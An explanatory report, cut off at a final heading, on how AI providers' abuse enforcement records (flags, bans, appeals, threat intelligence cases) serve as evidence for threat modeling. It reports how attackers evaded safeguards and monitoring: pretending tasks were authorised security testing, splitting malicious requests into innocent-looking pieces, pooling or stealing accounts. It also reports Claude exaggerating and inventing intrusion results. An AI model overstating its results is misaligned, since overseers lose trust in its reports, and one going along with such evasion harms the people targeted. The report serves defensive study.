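# Abuse enforcement records as evidence for threat modeling and safety training

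## What is an abuse enforcement record and how is it made?

Companies that offer large language models to the public, such as Anthropic with Claude and OpenAI with ChatGPT, set rules for their use and employ staff to enforce them. These staff look for misuse, review it, ban accounts and sometimes investigate the people behind them. An *enforcement record* is anything the company stores because it suspected or acted on misuse, such as an automated flag, a user's complaint, a ban, an appeal or a file on a suspected criminal group. Most of these records stay inside the company, but a few cases appear in *threat intelligence reports*, which are published accounts of who misused a service, how they did it, and what the company did about it.

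The records interest safety researchers because they show what real people tried to do, whereas people who write test prompts have to guess. Researchers can use the records to build *threat models*, which are structured descriptions of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. They can also use them to train the model itself to respond differently to risky requests, or to train a *classifier*, a separate model that scores how likely a request, response or account is to involve misuse. They can turn past misuse into evaluations that test how a new model or safeguard handles similar misuse, and they can try to forecast how the risk will develop. How well each use works depends on the kind of record, because some kinds can prove much more than others.

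| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier score | A model rated this text or account as resembling misuse | Whether any misuse took place |
| User report | Somebody complained, and under what heading | Whether the complaint was right |
| Ban with a reason code | The provider decided that the account broke a particular rule | Whether anyone intended or suffered harm |
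| Appeal outcome | A second look upheld or reversed the decision | Whether the bans that nobody appealed were right |
| Child-safety report | The provider found apparent child abuse material or conduct and reported it | Whether the AI contributed anything |
| Case file | What a set of linked accounts did on one provider's service | What the same people did elsewhere, and often who they are |
| Published case | Misuse of this kind has happened at least once, by the provider's account | How common it is |

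### The first flag

A chatbot provider can find out in two main ways that someone is using an account to write messages for an investment scam. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) distinguishes between them. (The Digital Services Act is the EU law that requires online services to account for their content moderation.) The company's own systems can find the violation, which is called proactive detection, or someone else can point it out, which is called user reporting and which Anthropic labels reactive.

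To find abuse proactively, Anthropic mostly uses classifiers, which are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular types of violation during a conversation. It also uses hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with those of known child sexual abuse material. The filing covers May to December 2025, and only the features of the Claude.ai website that fall under the Act.

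Classifiers and user reports are likely to turn up different kinds of misuse. A classifier finds the kinds it was built to find. A user report requires someone to see the content and object to it. When a scammer uses a private chat, usually only the scammer sees the output there, and the victim receives a message without knowing which service, if any, wrote it. User reports are therefore probably skewed towards content that people share, such as public links to conversations or the custom chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store.

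Public statistics blur this distinction. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts user reports under the category the complainant picked, even when its reviewers later found a different violation or none. Any action not preceded by a government order or formal notice is counted as "own-initiative" moderation, a label that suggests proactive detection but also covers reactive enforcement. Maynard, a blogger who compared the filings of 24 very large online platforms for the second half of 2025, found that automated detection made up between 0% and about 99% of the own-initiative total, depending on the platform. The totals are also not counts of offenders, because OpenAI may log several actions against a single piece of content and records warnings under the heading for suspensions.

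If a classifier flags the scam account, it produces a score, which leaves out most of what a person would want to know. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic met this problem after letting Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from a developer testing a page or from a click farm defrauding advertisers. Each click looks harmless by itself, and a classifier that gives each exchange a single score can't show the pattern across them.

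Their remedy was to have a model summarise each exchange, then summarise the summaries, usually for one user at a time, with citations to representative exchanges that a human reviewer could open. Staff who compared the first-level summaries with the originals judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding about harm. The system also flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors, a kind of misuse that its instructions didn't list. But the method reduces up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) to a few hundred. The summary also states the user's intent, so a researcher who later gets it without the conversation has only the model's opinion of that intent.

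### How much a flag is worth

This depends on three quantities. *Recall* is the share of abusive accounts that the classifier flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are abusive. The *base rate* is the share of all accounts that are abusive.

Take a service with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are abusive, a base rate of 0.01%. The classifier catches 95% of the abusive accounts, so 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 999,900, which comes to about 5,000. The enforcement team now has about 5,095 flags:

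$$\text{precision} = \frac{95}{95 + 5{,}000} \approx 1.9\%$$

This is a good classifier. An account it flags is more than 180 times as likely to be abusive as one picked at random. But abuse is so rare here that more than 98% of the accounts it flags belong to innocent users. If 10,000 of the million accounts were abusive, the same classifier would produce 9,500 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones, and its precision would be 66%. Precision therefore depends on the population as well as on the classifier. This affects how to read the precision and recall indicators in the EU's new reporting template, which Maynard describes in *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data*.

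Suppose human reviewers check all 5,095 flags, confirming 90% of the abusive accounts and, by mistake, 2% of the innocent ones. They would confirm about 86 abusive accounts and 100 innocent ones, a precision of 46%. A confirmed case is thus much stronger evidence than a flag, but under these illustrative assumptions it would still be wrong more often than right. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers and the classifier err independently, but both might mistake a novelist writing a swindler's dialogue for a real swindler.

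Recall is harder to measure because it requires knowing about abusive accounts that nobody flagged. Sumers and colleagues scored their system's precision and recall against human reviewers' judgments. Those judgments are a reasonable standard for misuse that reviewers see.

### Review, warnings and bans

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained reviewers assess a flag. They read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, using secure systems with limited access to user information. They can find a violation, pass the case up for more detailed review, or dismiss or deprioritise it as "low risk or non-violative".

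A reviewer may dismiss a flag because it was wrong, or because the risk is low even if the flag was right. Anyone who later uses all the dismissed flags as examples of innocent behaviour will therefore mislabel some of them.

Sometimes no person reads the conversation. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, wrote in mid-2025 that an AI model may review flagged material by default, and that people might step in when the automated review is unavailable or not confident enough. Employees can then open the prompts only from secured workstations, after a manager approves the request. The abuse monitoring system doesn't store the prompts and responses that go through automated review, so nobody can later use it to check the verdict against the text. Customers with highly sensitive data can apply to have human review switched off, though Microsoft acknowledges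 that this may make detection less accurate.

If reviewers agree that the account is writing scam messages, the provider can respond with something milder than a ban. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the company can add instructions to the model's prompt during a conversation to steer the response or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the model from responding. These measures are sensible as protection, but the resulting record shows only the attempt, not how much help the model would have given without them.

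Enforcement records also include warnings. In its report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's history of violations and sends warnings about possible termination, while the individual violations that may lead to termination are typically found through manual review. A warning alone is weak evidence because, according to OpenAI's help pages, it means that activity "may conflict" with the rules. Anthropic ties warnings to violations across the whole account of a business that builds on Claude through its API, so one warning may reflect the conduct of many end users.

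The meaning of a ban depends on its reason code. Anthropic gives three reasons for banning an account: repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, and account creation from an unsupported location. A student who is banned for signing up from an unsupported country, and who only asked for help with an essay, counts the same as a banned scammer. A list of bans without reason codes is therefore nearly useless as a sample of misuse. Ban counts can also overstate the number of people involved. OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones, so one persistent scammer can account for many bans.

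A banned user can appeal. OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* that it may reassess a decision based on additional information from the user, so an appeal is one of the few points at which the user's own explanation enters the record. It is also one of the few points at which a provider marks its own labels as wrong, as Anthropic did 42,000 times in the first half of 2026. The lack of an appeal doesn't confirm that a ban was correct, because a wrongly banned student may give up, just as a scammer may open another account instead of appealing.

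### Reports to outside authorities

Child sexual abuse material has a separate reporting process, in which reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for them. As OpenAI described its process in 2024, the company temporarily removes an image or video that a classifier flags, and a human moderator decides whether it is illegal. If it is, the company removes it permanently and reports it.

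Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matches, 2,018 came from a classifier for material not yet in the databases, and 193 concerned other conduct such as grooming or trafficking. A hash match leaves little doubt about the content because it ties the file to known abuse material, while a classifier hit on new material depends on a new judgment about the content. Both methods look for files that users upload, so most of these reports are strong evidence of what users possessed but almost no evidence of what the AI did for them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the same six months. The gap could reflect differences in user numbers, features or detection effort, and it isn't possible to tell which from the totals alone.

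Threats of violence may be referred to the police, but the threshold for a referral is higher than for a ban. OpenAI investigates the most serious cases further, using structured risk criteria, and notifies law enforcement when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It made more than 200 of these referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't say how many users or conversations they came from.

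The gap between the two thresholds can matter a great deal. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account over activity related to gun violence but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for telling the police. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, as 정 (2026) recounts in the Korean legal column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*. Lawsuits allege that staff had recommended alerting the police and that the company's global affairs team blocked it, which OpenAI denies, according to Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The lack of a referral therefore did not mean that the risk was low. 정 (2026) argues that companies should preserve the grounds for such decisions, and the chain of approval, in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

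Material can also be lost when a company refers a case to the authorities. According to Rijo, a man was arrested in Brazil after a referral, and his lawyer says OpenAI handed over only the man's queries, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not judge from that material what the AI contributed.

### From case file to published case

Few accounts get a full investigation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps in its investigators' work: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen (improve the safeguards) and share. The investigators also get leads from sources other than the classifiers. Anthropic says they compare unusual spikes in activity with typical usage, check outside threat data against internal systems, and watch forums where hackers gather. If the scam account was one of thirty run by the same people, an investigator would probably notice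 at this stage. The resulting case file would describe the whole operation, while the earlier records each described a single account.

An enforcement record can grow well beyond the activity that started the investigation. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a self-described expert community whose website was full of copied and misattributed academic work. OpenAI arranged the published case under four headings: actor, AI activity, non-AI activity and impact. The non-AI activity is usually the hardest part for a provider to see. OpenAI also observes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that an actor may use different AI models at different points in the work. When activity is spread out this way, each provider has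 a record of only part of it.

*Attribution* is a judgment, made with a stated level of confidence, about who is behind an account. Anthropic attempts it only "where the evidence allows", and gives the actors it tracks internal labels so that analysts can follow a group without claiming to know who its members are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls its attribution of one espionage operation "consistent with public reporting" that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. It describes some data thieves as suspected affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters. People who retell these cases can easily drop such qualifiers. Attribution is also getting harder because, according to Anthropic, AI lets individuals do what used to take a skilled team, so sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation.

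The same publication tries to assess *uplift*, the extra speed, scale or skill that an actor gains from using AI compared with working without it. Investigators can see what the actor did with Claude but have to estimate what the actor would have managed without it, so claims about uplift are less certain than the description of events.

Anthropic shares what it learns with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", and publishes some of it. Readers of the published cases can't check the company's interpretation against the full conversations. Anthropic also writes that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had identified. The imaginary scam account would probably never be included, even if accounts like it far outnumber the published ones.

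## What have public disclosures of misuse shown?

OpenAI's first threat intelligence report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (February 2024), named five hacking groups whose accounts the company had closed. Microsoft published a companion report at the same time. Two of the groups had ties to China (Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon), and one each to Iran (Crimson Sandstorm), North Korea (Emerald Sleet) and Russia (Forest Blizzard). They had mostly wanted help with routine tasks, such as looking things up, translating papers, fixing errors in code and writing simple scripts. Forest Blizzard researched satellite communications and radar. Emerald Sleet looked for experts on defence issues and drafted text that it probably meant for phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant harmful software.

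OpenAI concluded that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what was already possible with public non-AI tools. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) described AI as one more productivity tool for attackers and reported no significant attacks using the models that the two companies monitored closely.

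Microsoft supplied the leads by starting from computers and accounts it already knew belonged to hacking groups, then passing what it found to OpenAI. The attribution was strong because Microsoft had followed these groups for years, but the method could only find groups that somebody was already following. Microsoft also presented the five groups as a sample, at a time when it tracked more than 300. The judgment of limited benefit is therefore good evidence about these five groups and the models of 2023, but much weaker evidence about state hackers in general.

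OpenAI's later reports reached a similar conclusion for some time. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks, which it found were typically adding AI to their existing methods. Its models refused openly malicious requests, so the hackers mostly made dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and probably put the answers to harmful use elsewhere. Some used several companies' models. One Chinese-language group got help from ChatGPT with phishing messages and malware, and looked into automating more of its work with the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given any of the hackers a new offensive capability.

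### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

A month later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a much more ambitious operation. Anthropic had detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's term for an actor that misuses AI). The group wanted intelligence from about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It used Claude Code, a version of Claude for programming that can run commands.

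A human operator picked each target. Several copies of Claude then examined the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote up what they found. Once a person approved the next step, Claude broke in, collected passwords, moved through the network and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. A person then decided what to keep. The operators had told Claude that this was authorised security testing, and each task looked legitimate when Claude saw it in isolation.

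Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was only about 4%. But both figures appear to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software that coordinated the copies of Claude, which people had to do. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without the AI. This is closer to an estimate of uplift than the 80 to 90% figure is, but it is still one investigator's judgment, and outsiders can't see any measurement that supports it.

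Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them, and it notified victims and authorities. Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Investigators who rely on conversation logs have the same problem, because Claude may have reported a break-in that didn't succeed.

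Some retellings blurred the difference between targets and victims. CyberScoop reported that the group breached at least 30 organisations. The entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking campaigns and techniques, lists data theft among the operations that Claude performed at about 30 entities. But MITRE is more cautious than Anthropic about attribution, and describes the actor only as having a "likely China nexus".

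*Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, in The Stack, quotes a statement in which Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Klein told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that the targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Office hours would fit anyone in the same time zone, so the overlaps with known groups are the main evidence. Klein said he could not disclose all the evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether "high confidence" was justified.

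### What the critics wanted to see

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the GTG-1002 report contained no *indicators of compromise*, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can use to check their own systems for the same attacker. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. In the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray also criticised the lack of indicators. Others doubted the report's substance. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the report a "marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who didn't believe that attackers could get more out of the models than everyone else can.

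Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That may have protected some organisations, but the public still could not check Anthropic's account of what happened.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really sped up compared with standard tools, how often the model had made things up, and how often people had to step in. Indicators such as internet addresses could not have answered these questions, because they can help confirm that an attack happened but not whether Claude or a person found the way in.

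Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, agreed that Claude gives attackers speed and scale, but she told CyberScoop that it was an odd choice for a Chinese state group. The group could have used a private model and would have expected Anthropic to detect its use of Claude, she said, so perhaps it wanted to be seen. Later cases make this explanation less convincing. Chinese influence operators kept using ChatGPT to write about American AI policy, which OpenAI called ironic and could not explain, and a Russian espionage group built much of its operation around Claude. With so many state-linked groups using American models, convenience or quality seems a likelier motive than publicity.

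### A Russian campaign that outsiders could partly check

Anthropic described the Russian case, GTG-20006, in September 2026. At least one of the operators spoke Russian, and their methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage. The operators sought government, military and diplomatic secrets, mostly Ukrainian and European, and the technology of companies that make drones and drone parts.

The group used AI at every stage. Automated workflows drew up target lists, set up and sent phishing messages, ran parts of the intrusions and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products detected the group's malware, and rebuilt it when they did. People stepped in mainly to refine these workflows, though they still decided whom to target. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden onto defenders, who used to slow an attacker down each time they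 learned to detect a tool. It says attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory", so the claim is more a warning about where the method could lead than a measured result.

Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations. The group stole email records from at least eight organisations, a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi, in order to reach the devices of travellers connected with Ukraine.

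Microsoft (2026) had already described the hotel operation at the end of July and attributed it to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard, despite some similarities to an earlier operation by Forest Blizzard. Western intelligence agencies link Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Microsoft's account is good outside evidence that the campaign existed and of who was behind it. However, Microsoft's and Anthropic's attributions aren't fully independent, because Anthropic knew of Microsoft's findings when it published. According to CyberInsider's *Microsoft links hotel Wi-Fi hacks to Russian Midnight Blizzard hackers*, Microsoft also saw signs of AI-assisted operations as early as February. This helps confirm that the group used AI, but doesn't show how much difference AI made.

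This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of its cases. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, wrote that security experts largely applauded the report, and that its in-depth analysis and indicators set it apart from similar reports by OpenAI. Martin also noted that Anthropic gave no overall figures for how much misuse it detects. The indicators largely address Beaumont's objection. Easterly's questions remain mostly unanswered, because Anthropic lists the tasks AI performed at each stage but doesn't show how often the AI failed or how long the same tasks would have taken with ordinary tools.

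Some security professionals worry that harsh reactions will discourage companies from disclosing misuse. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, pointed out that the public knows of these cases only because Anthropic investigated them. He warned that companies will stop publishing such reports if nobody rewards or requires them.

### An exploit without a conversation

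In Google's best-known case, by contrast, Google had the attackers' code but not their conversations with an AI. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first *zero-day exploit* that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Prominent criminals, whom Google did not name, were planning to use this one against many victims at once. The flaw was in a popular tool for administering computer systems and would have let someone with a valid password get past the second login check. Google worked with the tool's maker to disrupt the plan and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

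Google has high confidence that the criminals used an AI model both to find the flaw and to develop an exploit for it, though it doesn't believe they used its own model, Gemini. The script was full of explanatory comments, followed a tidy textbook layout and included a severity rating that a model had apparently made up.

These features are strong evidence that a model helped write the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked for help with the code. Google relies on the type of flaw as evidence that a model found it. The programmer had built a mistaken assumption into the logic of the login system, an error that conventional scanning tools tend to miss and language models are comparatively good at spotting. That makes discovery by AI plausible, but a person could still have found the flaw.

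More direct evidence came in September, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group it calls GTG-10007 had used Claude to search for flaws around the clock. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In separate research, the group used its own test lab to confirm several unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic could observe Claude's part in the search, whereas Google had to infer the AI's part from the finished script. Anthropic identified two undergraduates among the operators of a larger team, one of whom had already interned at a security company. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the operation as the work of two undergraduates, which makes the case seem like stronger evidence of what beginners can do than it is.

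### Influence campaigns and their audiences

AI appears to have changed covert influence campaigns less. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* found that the campaigns OpenAI had disrupted had not significantly increased their audiences by using its services. Two years later, the Google report that described the zero-day found that influence operators used Gemini for research, translation and content creation, but had not gained a breakthrough capability from it. Google also hadn't found the generated content in circulation.

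Accounts that OpenAI banned in 2026 show why AI may contribute little to a large operation. The accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed research institute based in Israel, whose index of national "sovereignty" favoured Russia over Western countries. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide signs of this in the English text. OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, but did not attribute them to any state agency.

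The operators in Russia mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts and replies promoting the institute, and they also used it to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels. OpenAI's models did not write the institute's articles. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 and found that the institute had copied 34 from elsewhere. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light, which suggests machine translation from a Slavic language. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

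Most of the posts got few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence campaign has spread. Category One means the campaign stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. Anthropic uses the same scale, so readers can compare cases across the two companies. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one such case, involving two sets of accounts that probably originated in China.

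| Campaign | Who ran it, by the company's account | Main outlets | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" (OpenAI) | Probably people in China, institution unknown | Accounts on X | One |
| About 70 fake news sites (Anthropic) | A French advertising agency, clients unconfirmed | Its own sites and linked X accounts | Two |
| International Burke Institute (OpenAI) | Very likely people in Russia | Social media and Telegram | Low Three |
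| Radio Lengo Songo (Anthropic) | A coordinator for a Russian influence organisation | FM radio in the Central African Republic, Telegram, local news | Four |

The fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but attracted few readers, while the highest-rated campaign had a radio station. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) offers a closer comparison, in which some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views and others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more than the use of AI. The scale measures only exposure, not whether anyone changed their mind. A low rating may also just mean that the company intervened early, as Anthropic says it did with the fake news sites.

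### Why the companies' findings differ

Anthropic's account of hacking sounds far more alarming than OpenAI's, partly because the two companies test for uplift differently. In October 2025 OpenAI asked whether its models had given hackers anything they could not have got from public sources. Anthropic asks how much more harm an actor did with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. If a group that used to break into one company a month now uses AI to break into ten by the same familiar methods, it has gained a great deal of uplift by Anthropic's test but no new capability by OpenAI's. Anthropic itself writes that none of the hacking operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely novel technique.

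The products also differed. The malware developer in OpenAI's October 2025 report asked ChatGPT for pieces of code to use elsewhere, and OpenAI states that its models did not run any of the tools. Claude Code could carry out the work itself. Klein described the same change among Anthropic's users. In March 2025 hackers were copying text out of a chat window. They began to build tools faster after the release of Claude Code, and in September GTG-1002 automated much of an operation. Dates can't explain the contrast between the malware developer and GTG-1002, because GTG-1002 was active only weeks before OpenAI published its report.

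Models had improved a great deal since 2024, so dates matter more in that comparison. Even the September 2026 report lags behind the best models. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in these cases, except for one in which someone copied a model's abilities by training another on its answers. OpenAI's 2026 reports discussed here mostly concern scams and influence campaigns, so they neither confirm nor contradict Anthropic's findings about hacking. The two companies' findings on influence campaigns largely agree, as Anthropic also found that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement.

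Google's reporting is a better check on the hacking claims, because it combines what the company sees on Gemini with its own research and evidence from the victims its Mandiant unit helps. Google, too, found a shift towards autonomous tools. For example, a suspected Chinese group used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm. But Google also found that attackers, like everyone else, most often use AI for research and troubleshooting.

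That finding is compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI directly executed or orchestrated a majority of the operations in its September report, because that report covers only selected cases. The spread of this approach from one type of actor to others is more informative. In November 2025 Anthropic had found one state-sponsored group working this way. By September 2026 it had found similar methods among criminals, Russian spies and a single French-speaking hacktivist, who got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

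Real-world impact is hardest to establish when the evidence comes only from the offenders. OpenAI banned a network, probably in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men. The scammers' messages to ChatGPT suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Scammers might inflate such numbers to impress their bosses, and this group used ChatGPT to help write its daily reports.

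A ban or a refusal doesn't show that an operation stopped. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. ChatGPT evidently wasn't essential, but the operators may still have gotten uplift from other AI, because the reports also described the use of Chinese models on their own computers. OpenAI learned of that work only because the user had ChatGPT edit the reports.

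## Which misuse is missing from the records?

Misuse can be missing from published cases for seven reasons. It may happen on another company's model, or on one the abuser runs privately. The provider may not store the conversation. A reseller may hide the user, or the abuser may split the work across several accounts and models. Some harmful requests look ordinary. Investigators have limited time, and the company chooses which of their findings to publish.

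Because these filters act one after another, their effects multiply. If four filters each let through half of the cases that reach them, about 6% remain. The *detection probability*, the chance that a given act of misuse ends up in the records, can therefore be very low even if no single safeguard is especially bad. The filters also remove some kinds of misuse more than others, so the recorded cases differ systematically from the unrecorded ones, which is called *selection bias*.

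### Other models and unstored conversations

Google Threat Intelligence Group believes the criminals behind the AI-built zero-day exploit did not use Gemini. If so, Google's records of Gemini use contain nothing about how they made it. Another provider may have the conversations, but if the criminals used an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, probably no provider has a record.

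Some actors use hosted and private models together. Anthropic banned a consultant, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local models, so the ban didn't affect it. Anthropic has evidence of how the consultant built it but can't observe its use.

Strict safeguards on one model may also push misuse to other models. Employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, but its safeguards hindered them and they gave up. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic noticed the switch partly because some of the work stayed on Claude. If all of it had moved to other companies' models, Anthropic might have seen only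 that the attempts on Fable had stopped.

A provider doesn't keep records of all traffic, even on its own models. Some customers, for good privacy reasons, choose a service arrangement called *zero data retention*, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and outputs. Automated checks may still block a request as it arrives, but investigators can't return to the conversation later or search old traffic for a pattern they have just learned to recognise.

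A provider can also turn its own detection off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. The contractors may have done nothing wrong, but the lack of biology flags isn't evidence of that, because the filters that would have raised them weren't running.

### Resellers and stolen access

A reseller gives other people access to a model through accounts it controls. The provider sees those accounts, but often not the people behind them. For example, customers of the Chinese company Moonshot thought they were using its Kimi model while Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of their requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic judged that one customer, who was analysing surveillance footage of a single individual, was probably linked to the Chinese military. That customer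 had no reason to think Anthropic could see the work.

Stolen access also makes the records misleading, because they point to the wrong person. The French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic caught in 2026 ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The hacktivist's traffic blended in with the key owners' traffic. A provider that treats each account as one person could miss the intruder or blame the customer.

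Software for sharing access to AI models is widely available. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to 64 AI services so that other programs can use it. Of these projects, 93% were created in 2026, although the search would have missed older projects that their owners had deleted. About 19% of the routes to a model could choose or rotate between accounts. Hou and colleagues counted software, not abusers, and many users may only want free AI. But Google Threat Intelligence Group found a state-linked Chinese hacking group using tools that pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Pooling can hide an individual's pattern of use from safety monitoring.

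Identity checks only partly help. According to *Claude Users Face Mandatory ID Verification*, Anthropic reserved the right to check users of its personal plans from July 2026, but business customers are exempt. Even if a reseller passes the check, the provider doesn't know who the reseller's customers are.

### Divided work and ordinary requests

Anthropic banned an Iranian actor who had used 16 single-user organisations on Claude to build tools for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the work into smaller tasks that each looked harmless. A collection of this actor's refused requests would therefore contain mostly the blunt attempts and leave out much of what worked.

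Sometimes no single provider can see the whole scheme. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps, on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The studio told users that everyone on the apps was human. Its instructions to Claude looked like an ordinary role-play app's, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Models from other companies suggested replies for hired workers and produced profile pictures.

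Other misuse consists of ordinary office work. A buyer in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, request prices and draft tender documents, probably for Russian government and defence customers. In briefings to their director, the buyer openly described the purpose as avoiding European trade controls, but each request to a supplier looked routine. A classifier that scores one exchange at a time would probably catch the briefings and miss the purchasing.

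### What investigators look at and what companies publish

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Nobody can investigate that many individually, so nearly all of these bans must come from automated or bulk decisions. Anthropic says it often removes accounts tied to reseller networks through broad action against account abuse. A scammer's account could be removed this way without anyone learning about the scam, and the record would then show only the ban.

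What investigators find also depends on where they search. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 biology research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. Because the search covered only those institutions, it doesn't show whether similar work is more common there than elsewhere. Detection can also depend on tips from outsiders. Anthropic found the account behind the Radio Lengo Songo campaign only after the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner pointed it out, even though the campaign was producing material for daily radio broadcasts.

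Most of the remaining cases are not published, and Anthropic acknowledges that the ones it publishes are not typical. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development until September 2026. The lack of earlier reports was therefore weak evidence about whether anyone had tried.

### Why skilled abusers look rare

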